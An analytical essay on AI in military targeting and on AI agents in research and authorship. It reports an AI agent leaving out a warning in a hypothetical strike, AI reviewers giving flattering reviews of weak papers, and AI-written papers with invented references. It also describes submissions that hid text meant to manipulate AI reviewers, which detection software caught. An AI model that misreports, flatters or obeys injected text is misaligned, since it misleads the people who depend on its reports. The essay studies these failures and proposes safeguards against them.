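According to The Decoder, an analyst had recorded that the building was a school, but in a system that was not linked to the target database. Report.az's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) relays a different account from CNN, in which American commanders disregarded a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date.

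These may be two separate warnings, which would call for different remedies. If the note never reached the people choosing targets, a connection between the two systems could have delivered it. If commanders received a warning and carried on, they would have needed a rule like the one for radio clearances, which requires the receiver to respond to the content before anyone goes further.

The accounts of AI's part also conflict. Commanders certainly used AI in the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which ran the war, used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven system. Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Claude and similar tools flagged potential targets, but none of this shows that AI picked the school.

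In September, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship report and the school strike. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, cites public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in Minab, but the senators offered no evidence of their own. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that people were at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had helped to pick targets but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

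Most of these accounts are compatible with the military having used an old record. Air Force Times reports preliminary findings that Central Command created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school. A person working from that data could have chosen the same building, so the old record by itself doesn't implicate AI.

AI could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If checking a target properly takes an hour, checking 1,000 in a day would take 42 people working without a break. Planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war, in which case the rate of strikes is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked this one.

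Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, the programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command that failed to verify its intelligence had no excuse. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do the job.

Investigators could narrow the question with the system's logs, which should show when the school entered the target list, whether a person or a program put it there, and what the approving officer had on screen. Legal responsibility for the strike is a separate question. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

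## The US rule on human judgment in the use of force

The Pentagon's findings on Minab may show that officers trusted bad data without breaking any rule about AI. The main American rule on machines and lethal force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons and has little to do with the advice that leads someone to fire them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces the directive to November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version.

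Under the directive, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this doesn't require a human "in the loop" to approve each attack, though officials often think it does. A person has to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which may then operate on its own. Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe what the military does, but the directive doesn't require it.

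The text also does not define "appropriate". According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

### Which weapons need approval

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target.

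| Kind of weapon | Example | Who picks the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | The operator | No |
| Autonomous, with an operator who can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself | The weapon | No, if it only defends against attacks and fires only at objects |
| Autonomous | A drone that searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds | The weapon | Yes |

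Three senior officials must approve a weapon in the last row before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for input. They also look at the risk to people and things that aren't targets, the plans for testing, and a legal review. If the weapon's algorithms or intended targets change substantially, it must go through the approval process again.

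The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders can't tell how often weapons are reviewed or the review is waived. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. The directive binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, is exempt.

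Even for weapons, it can be hard to tell the first row from the last. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose.

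The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a yearly review afterward. On 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force, and it is unclear whether the department has replaced it since.

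### Advice from software

The directive doesn't apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that tells an analyst what a ship is carrying or an agent that drafts a plan of attack, because neither is armed.

The boundary is odd because the directive covers some of the same work when a weapon does it. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes finding possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking the ones the operator has chosen. If the computer on a missile launcher ranks targets, the department has to test it realistically and give operators a display they can understand. Those requirements probably don't apply to an agent at headquarters that ranks the same targets and sends the list to the launcher.

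A lawyer could argue that the directive covers targeting software, because it takes its meaning of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to function. Tan finds it unclear where agents that propose courses of action belong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would settle the matter by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

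A rule could cover software that names a target or recommends an attack without covering everything that influences where bombs fall, such as weather forecasts, maps and spreadsheets. Three senior officials can't review all of those, which is a reason to keep the rule narrow. Some in Congress are moving towards such a rule. NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't explain what those are. In June the bill had yet to reach the Senate floor. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, also asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when software recommends the targets.

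Software outside the directive still has to comply with the laws of war, which apply whatever tools an officer uses, and with the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. Under those principles, people stay responsible for AI and should be able to trace how it works, but the principles don't require approval from three senior officials.

### The push to become "AI-first"

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 has a different aim, which is to build an "AI-first" fighting force. Military Times reports that this means redesigning how the military works around what AI can now do. In June the department launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight in its announcement. Agent Network seems to be the kind of software that the directive excludes.

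The strategy and the directive don't contradict each other, because a commander can routinely get options from agents and still exercise judgment. But the strategy increases the number of decisions that start with software, and the directive's checks apply only to weapons.

In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials building ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project once it was in use. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so these results may not hold for the rest. The office that teaches the guidelines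 had filled three of its ten posts.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons, said in November that the military still relies more on human-led work than on AI to develop targets. "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

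### One order, three agents and an operator

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander writes at 6 p.m., "Stop supply trucks from reaching the enemy's front line before dawn. Avoid harm to civilians." Three AI agents turn the order into a strike, and a missile operator launches it.

| Who | What they had | What they did | How they could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The purpose of the order, but no particular target | Wrote "supply trucks", meaning army trucks | Define the term, or ask to see any target with conflicting reports |
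| Intelligence agent | A drone picture of 12 trucks at a warehouse, and a relief agency's message that it had rented the warehouse that morning | Reported 12 supply trucks and "one unconfirmed report of civilian use" | Hold the site back until a person had read the message |
| Planning agent | The order and the intelligence agent's report | Took "supply trucks" to mean any trucks with supplies, chose the warehouse, and left out the unconfirmed report | Ask the commander which trucks counted, or keep the warning |
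| Targeting agent | The plan and a list of available missiles | Picked a missile and wrote a request: "Enemy supply convoy, 12 trucks" | Reject a target with no source attached |
| Operator | The request and the drone picture | Saw 12 trucks in the right place and approved the launch within a minute | Refuse, or ask who had identified the trucks |

The trucks were carrying flour for a refugee camp.

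The commander knew what the order meant but never saw the relief agency's message. The intelligence agent had the message and included a warning in its report, but the planning agent left the warning out. After that, nobody further along could have known anything was in doubt. The operator, the last person able to prevent the strike, had the least reason to do so. Comparing the request with the drone picture didn't reveal the problem, because the trucks were exactly where the request placed them.

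The missile counts as semi-autonomous under the directive because it goes where the operator sends it, so it needs no senior review. It is less clear whether the operator chose the target, because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the planning agent identified this one. If the agents and the missile counted as one weapon system, that system might be autonomous, unless looking at the target for a minute and approving it counts as choosing it. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said of such cases, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

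### Can responsibility disappear?

Long before language models, two philosophers argued that a strike like this might leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for design faults, and the operator is responsible for ignoring the manual. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so it seems unjust to blame either.

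Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could act unpredictably, and they don't control what it learns. The commander ordered its use, but the more the aircraft makes its own choices, the less those choices follow from the order. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful death, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

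The planning agent's mistake partly fits. Its developers never saw the order, and the commander didn't imagine that anyone would read "supply trucks" that way.

The usual reply is that commanders are already held responsible for subordinates whose actions they can't predict. Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, military commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. They can be liable without having foreseen the particular crime. A commander who sends untrained soldiers into a town is responsible for that decision, and by the same reasoning, so is a commander who lets agents pass targets to a launcher. The commander is then responsible for the earlier choice to rely on the agents, which they controlled, rather than for the misreading.

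I find that persuasive as an account of military duty but weaker as criminal law. Command responsibility applies when subordinates commit crimes, and an agent can't commit one. An honest mistake about a target generally isn't a war crime either, so there might be nobody to prosecute even if human staff officers had misread the order in good faith. The army could still relieve the commander, and the state could pay compensation.

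Much of the gap therefore existed before AI. Agents add another problem, because a commander "should have known" about a weakness only if someone had measured it and passed on the result.

### The last person in the chain

Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails than that nobody will. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors even though the information they had in the control room was misleading.

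In the hypothetical strike, the log would show the operator's approval one minute after the request arrived. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. Software can't bear responsibility, so the official is right to exclude it, but that doesn't settle how much belongs to the operator and how much to the people who designed the screen, set the pace and connected the agents. A fair test would be whether the operator had the information, the time and the authority to stop the strike, and in this case the operator had only the authority.

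The president's June memorandum also makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads it as placing accountability for AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the memorandum's sentence on accountability refers to obligations about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, and doesn't mention mistaken strikes.

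Dividing responsibility also requires someone to find out what happened. Military Times reports that a Pentagon inspector general's review in May found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, its data platform had no more funding, and a senior committee had stopped meeting.

### Control or command

Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in 2018 with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. The hypothetical strike fails the first condition because the commander wanted to stop army supplies and the agents stopped flour. It probably fails the second too, unless the commander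 understood that the planning agent might drop warnings.

A rival idea, "meaningful human command", puts more weight on what people decide beforehand. In a chapter that first circulated in 2023, Kate Devitt compares it to the advance care directives that patients write in case they become unable to speak for themselves. Before a mission, commanders would set out what autonomous systems may do in situations that move too fast or last too long for anyone to supervise closely.

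For example, the commander could have ruled out any site that a relief agency had reported using in the past week. Software could check each target against those reports, so no operator would have to notice the problem within a minute. This approach requires people to foresee the danger and describe it in words that the agents interpret correctly. Meaningful control instead depends on a person who may lack the time or the facts when a decision is needed. The two can be combined by setting limits in advance and having a person see the evidence whenever a case falls outside them.

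### When an agent reads an order differently

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, uses the term "interpretive divergence" for cases where an agent understands a command differently from how the operator meant it. The planning agent's reading of "supply trucks" is an example. A drone that flies between fixed points can't make this mistake, because it doesn't interpret anything. An enemy could also cause interpretive divergence on purpose by planting false reports, so that a genuine order leads to the wrong action.

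Sahoo proposes to test for it before deployment. Operators would write typical orders and record what they mean by each one. Testers would add misleading context, and then compare the agent's interpretation with the recorded meaning. Each comparison gives a distance *d* between 0 (the same meaning) and 1 (a completely different one), and the score for *N* orders is

score = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ *d*

An agent that reads 99 orders perfectly and gets one completely wrong scores 1 − 1/100 = 0.99, whether the misread order was trivial or about a hospital. Sahoo's warning level for this score during a mission is 0.7, so an agent could completely misread 29 orders in 100 without triggering a warning. Reporting the worst misreading next to the average would help. The test also can't detect an ambiguity that the people writing down the meanings haven't noticed, and the commander in the example saw nothing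 ambiguous about "supply trucks".

A second measure, for corrections, divides the change in an agent's behaviour by the change the operator asked for. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere, for a score of 0.4.

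Sahoo combines six such measures into one "control quality" score, which equals the lowest of the six, and the software restricts the agents as the score falls. In the scenario, the score drops from 0.92 to 0.58 and recovers to 0.86, but that recovery doesn't follow from the formulas. One of the six measures is the share left of a budget for actions that can't be undone. That share has fallen to 0.71 by minute 28, and spent budget isn't restored, so the overall score can't rise above 0.71 unless someone enlarges the budget. Reaching 0.86 would take a budget about twice as large. The scheme is a proposal that nobody has tried on real drones, but measuring whether an agent obeys a correction is a good idea with or without the combined score.

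### What tests can establish

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and asked what they can show about agents. A case for using a system needs a claim, evidence, and an argument that the test evidence applies in the field. They think the argument is the weak part, because most testing assumes that the system in the field is the one the testers saw. After the test, an agent may choose new sources, call on other agents or build up memories, so it may behave differently even though nobody has updated it.

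Narrower claims are easier to support. Testers probably can't show that the three agents in the example will always plan safely, but they could show that the launcher's software rejects every request without a source, because that check doesn't depend on how an agent interprets an order. Richard and colleagues also suggest giving test results an expiry date and continuing to monitor agents in use.

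They identify one more assumption, that people can supervise the system, but leave assessing it to future work because that requires experiments with human operators. The directive's requirement of human judgment depends most on this assumption. One experiment would give operators requests like the one about the 12 trucks, some with mistakes, and vary the time allowed and whether the screen shows the original reports. The share of mistakes they caught would give some idea of what "appropriate" judgment requires.

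### The talks in Geneva

International law may not fill the gap soon. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and every country must agree to a decision. The countries gave themselves two more years to work on proposals, which may or may not be binding.

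The talks concern weapons that can select and attack a target without a person making the final decision. A planning agent that recommends a target to a person doesn't seem to fit that description, and neither does the hypothetical strike, because an operator approved it. The UN General Assembly addressed other military uses of AI in a separate resolution in December 2024. It asked governments for their views but set no rules.

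## Research teams of AI agents and who answers for their papers

In science, the people who sign a paper normally answer for its results. That rule is harder to apply when AI agents have done much of the work. Some research groups now organise agents like a university laboratory, with a head, specialists and regular meetings. Others let agents write whole papers and review them.

### A lab meeting of agents

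Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, gave AI agents the roles people play in a lab meeting. One agent acts as the principal investigator, or head of the lab, and leads specialists such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert. Another acts as a critic, looking for errors and faulty reasoning. In team meetings, all the agents discuss a question together. In individual meetings, one agent does a specific job. A human researcher sets the agenda and gives what the preprint calls "high-level feedback".

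The task was to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that would stick to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents started from four known nanobodies and combined three existing programs. ESM, a language model trained on proteins, estimated which changes to a nanobody were plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the changed nanobody and the viral protein would fit together, and Rosetta refined the prediction. The team then ranked the candidates by a weighted score and ended up with 92 designs.

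John Pak's laboratory at Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, tested the nanobody designs. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the study, reports that cells produced the designs in large amounts. It also reports that a changed version of the nanobody Nb21 gained the ability to bind the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and that a changed version of Ty1 gained the ability to bind JN.1. The changes to Ty1 were V32F, G59D, N54S and F32S, where V32F means that the building block valine at position 32 becomes phenylalanine. The procedure changed position 32 twice, so the finished nanobody differs from Ty1 in only three places.

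Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that the agents needed just a few days for the design work. Pak called their procedure creative but "very reasonable". Two of the 92 designs were promising, a rate of about 2 percent, which is useful if testing is cheap. Binding is only an early step towards a treatment.

The laboratory result is stronger evidence about the designs than anything the critic agent could have said, because an agent can persuade its colleagues to accept a bad design but can't persuade a nanobody to bind the virus in a test tube. We can learn little from the result about whether the meetings helped, since a single agent with the same three programs might have found designs that were just as good.

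People chose the problem, steered the discussion and ran the experiments. The paper lists five people as authors (Swanson, Wu, Bulaong, Pak and Zou) and no agents.

### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

Zou also helped to organise Agents4Science, a conference with the opposite rule, held online on 22 October 2025. An AI system had to be the first author of every paper, and people could only be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 papers, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models reviewed each of the other 253 and scored it from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

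| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's scores differed from the human ones by more than half the length of the scale on average. In one review, it called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the good results. Averaging the three models' scores didn't remove this problem. A paper with a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 from each of the other two models, and on the scale the conference borrowed, a 3 means leaning towards rejection.

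The AI reviewers also found real faults. One noticed that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Another criticised a transport study for covering only two overlapping lines at off-peak times, and the human reviewer made the same complaint. But no human expert reviewed the 174 papers that scored below 4, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected.

The most common error was in the references. The organisers' software searched the web for every reference and flagged 142 papers, or 56 percent, as having at least one that was possibly invented. Some flags may be false alarms, since a real but obscure source can be hard to find online. The authors also reported invented references, faulty code and claims that went beyond the evidence.

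Authors also had to state how much of each stage of the work AI had done. About 59 of the 253 papers were at least 95 percent AI at every stage. Going by the reported percentages, the organisers accepted around seven of these, or 12 percent, compared with about 21 percent of the rest. Papers with more human help did better, though their human authors may also have picked better problems. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system for automated research, reports that five fully AI-generated papers were accepted. One of the five came from Denario and received the maximum score. Denario's developers write that this paper still needed a few improvements and a reliable scaling analysis before it could go to a journal. Their system had produced it on a laptop, using very little data.

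The first International Conference on AI Scientists, also in 2025, used a similar arrangement. According to *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes the platform that ran it, 82 of the 114 submissions came from AI and 32 from people. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 42 papers. The AI scores correlated with the experts' decisions, and *AiraXiv* takes this as a sign that the reviews work. If the experts read the reviews before deciding, some of that agreement would come from the reviews influencing them.

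The study also reports that papers usually got higher AI scores after their authors revised them in response to AI feedback. The papers may have improved, or the authors may have learned what the AI reviewers score highly. A human expert could check whether the papers had improved by comparing the two versions without knowing which came first.

### When the reviewer resembles the author

In ordinary peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to two or three experts who had no part in it and who report separately. The editor relies on them to miss different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer overlooks a serious flaw 40 percent of the time. If their oversights are independent, all three miss the flaw with probability

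0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or about 6 percent. If the reviewers are three copies of one model that all overlook the same flaws, the figure stays at 40 percent, and the second and third reviews add nothing.

Review is even less reliable when the author is also a copy of the same model. A careful author model rereads its paper and fixes the errors it recognises, so the remaining errors are ones it did not recognise, and a copy is least likely to catch those. Readback between copies has the same weakness, but here the author has already removed the errors that are easiest to catch.

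Agents4Science reduced the risk of shared blind spots by using reviewer models from three companies. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.48, which means that one model's scores account for about 23 percent of the variation in another's. The models were therefore far from duplicating one another, but a correlation can't show how much of their agreement comes from recognising good papers and how much from sharing blind spots. The organisers had also adjusted the reviewers' instructions to match the scores that people had given to earlier papers from a machine-learning conference, and papers written mostly by AI may go wrong in other ways.

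Models don't necessarily favour papers that similar models helped to write. OpenAI's GPT models helped to write 62.5 percent of the accepted papers, more than any other family, but GPT-5 was still the harshest of the three reviewers. All three are now more than a year old, and newer models may write less flattering reviews.

Editors also count on reviewers to care about their reputations. Authors usually don't learn who reviewed their paper, but the editor knows and may stop trusting a reviewer who approves nonsense. A copy of Gemini that praises a weak paper loses nothing, and the next copy doesn't remember the mistake. One bad review also hardly affects the reputation of the company that built the model.

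A third assumption, which editors hardly need to think about, is that reviewers won't obey instructions in a manuscript. Two papers submitted to Agents4Science contained text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. The organisers' software detected the text, and neither paper was accepted. A human referee can ignore a sentence asking for a high score, but a language model receives the paper in the same context window as its own instructions and may follow the paper's instead.

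Human reviewing often falls short of these assumptions too. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that a program called EditorCheck scanned 512,000 papers from two publishers. In more than 10,000 of them, the editor in charge had recently written a paper with one of the authors.

### When AI papers build on one another

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had produced. It withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error in one manuscript broke its argument, and the other two failed because they used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

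People make sign errors too, and three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but the two later papers adopted the faulty result, much as agents in the network experiments accepted what their neighbours told them. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, had warned in June, in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, that inaccurate drafts are easy to produce and that errors spread as new results build on them.

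OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Outsiders would probably have taken much longer. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours with ChatGPT Pro. If a referee needed 40 hours per manuscript, one person working full time would need 28,880 hours, or about 16 years, to review all 722. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of them had a computer-checked proof.

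Mathematicians write such proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had published about half of its results without full verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the fully verified ones first.

Two months later, another company's model built on one of these manuscripts to get a stronger result. The invariant subspace problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of the space in place. On 2 December, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that the answer is no. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that Claude got its starting idea from an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker version of the problem. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November.

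Claude's proof doesn't depend on OpenAI's manuscript being right, because it comes with a Lean version. Go Check Yourself, an independent auditor of mathematical claims, rebuilt that version from scratch for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and found that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the famous problem or an easier one with a similar name, so the auditors went through the definitions and confirmed that it is the famous one.

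An AI agent working on mathematics can use another agent's ideas without trusting its conclusions, provided that someone runs a full formal check. Biologists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so Pak's laboratory had to make the nanobodies to find out whether they worked.

### Why a chatbot can't be an author

Most journals follow bodies that have ruled on AI authorship. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. It adds that they are not legal entities, so they can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

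The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) comes to the same conclusion by way of a general test. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically.
3. They approved the final version.
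4. They agreed to be accountable for all of it, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Under the current ICMJE (2026) guidance, chatbots do not qualify as authors because "they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity ...". People are therefore responsible for any material that AI helped to produce. They have to disclose how they used AI, and they shouldn't cite it as an author. In January, ICMJE expanded this guidance with a separate section on the use of AI in publishing.

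The four criteria work well when a person uses a chatbot to polish a paper, but badly when a model finds a proof by itself. Anthropic's researchers read Claude's argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation, so they could meet the second, third and fourth criteria. But Claude made the contribution that the first criterion describes, and it can't meet the fourth. Applied strictly, the rule leaves the paper with no author. This resembles the responsibility gap that philosophers describe for autonomous weapons, except that here people are willing to take responsibility and the rule excludes them from the byline.

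The share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. In August, 6 percent of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should sign such work.

### Human, company or model

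The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reserves both credit and responsibility for people. It makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for the citations. It withholds credit from machines because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Sixteen researchers drafted the declaration after a conference in the Netherlands. It has more than 4,400 signatories, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

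In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from a single model, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think a system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Michael Harris, who helped draft it, replies in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner that its clause on authorship is a political statement and does not follow from a universal concept of an author. The newsletter's *mathematics is not rational really* gives examples from physics. In 1988, the team behind a detector at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on its physics papers, but its engineers only on the first. If a community can choose its rule, as Harris says, another community could choose a different one.

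In May 2026 OpenAI was the sole named author of a paper disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. It defended the practice in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its announcement of the August results, arguing that claiming human authorship for a proof that AI generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI says of the proofs, "we take responsibility for their correctness".

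That promise is narrower than the Leiden one because it doesn't mention citations, where the experts found fault. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) raises another difficulty. It argues that if OpenAI releases the model and an outsider solves a problem with it in one prompt, the model has become a tool and OpenAI should no longer be an author. Two proofs that the same model found in the same way would then have different kinds of author, depending on who typed the prompt.

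Anthropic's December paper names the model as its author, "Claude (Anthropic)". OpenAI argues that a byline should show how a result came about. By that standard, Anthropic's byline is more accurate than OpenAI's, which names the company, because no company worked out the proof. Naming the company has a practical advantage, because a company can answer a letter and a court can hold it to a promise.

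Torres reports that Max Lieblich, a mathematician at the University of Washington, would credit AI like a human colleague, with co-authorship for a substantial contribution and an acknowledgement for lesser help. Lieblich thinks that asking people to "disclose" AI use implies that it is shameful.

ICMJE and the Leiden Declaration give credit and accountability to the same people. OpenAI separates them, crediting the system with the ideas and taking responsibility itself. Keeping them together gives people a reason to check more carefully, because their own names and careers depend on the result. But it would also give a mathematician who only asked the question credit for a discovery they didn't make.

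The companies are also competing for credit. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the million-dollar Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, using roughly 10,000 agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on closely related questions, asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to drop Alpöge as an author because he works for a competitor. Infobae reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians then signed a statement criticising OpenAI for rushing the result out without taking time to cite earlier work.

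### Who has to correct the paper

Suppose a student finds a mistake in a published result three years from now, and two other papers rely on that result. Someone has to answer the student, decide whether the mistake can be fixed, and warn the people who used the result.

| Who signs | Example | Who has to act | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | The Virtual Lab paper | All the authors, starting with the one named for correspondence | They may not understand the part that agents produced |
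| AI first, people as co-authors | Agents4Science | The human co-authors | Each may regard the AI's share as nobody's job |
| A company | OpenAI's May paper | The company, through whichever staff it assigns | Nobody in particular has promised to reply |
| A model, with the company in brackets | Anthropic's December paper | The company, by implication | The byline names no one who can act, and the model may no longer be in service |

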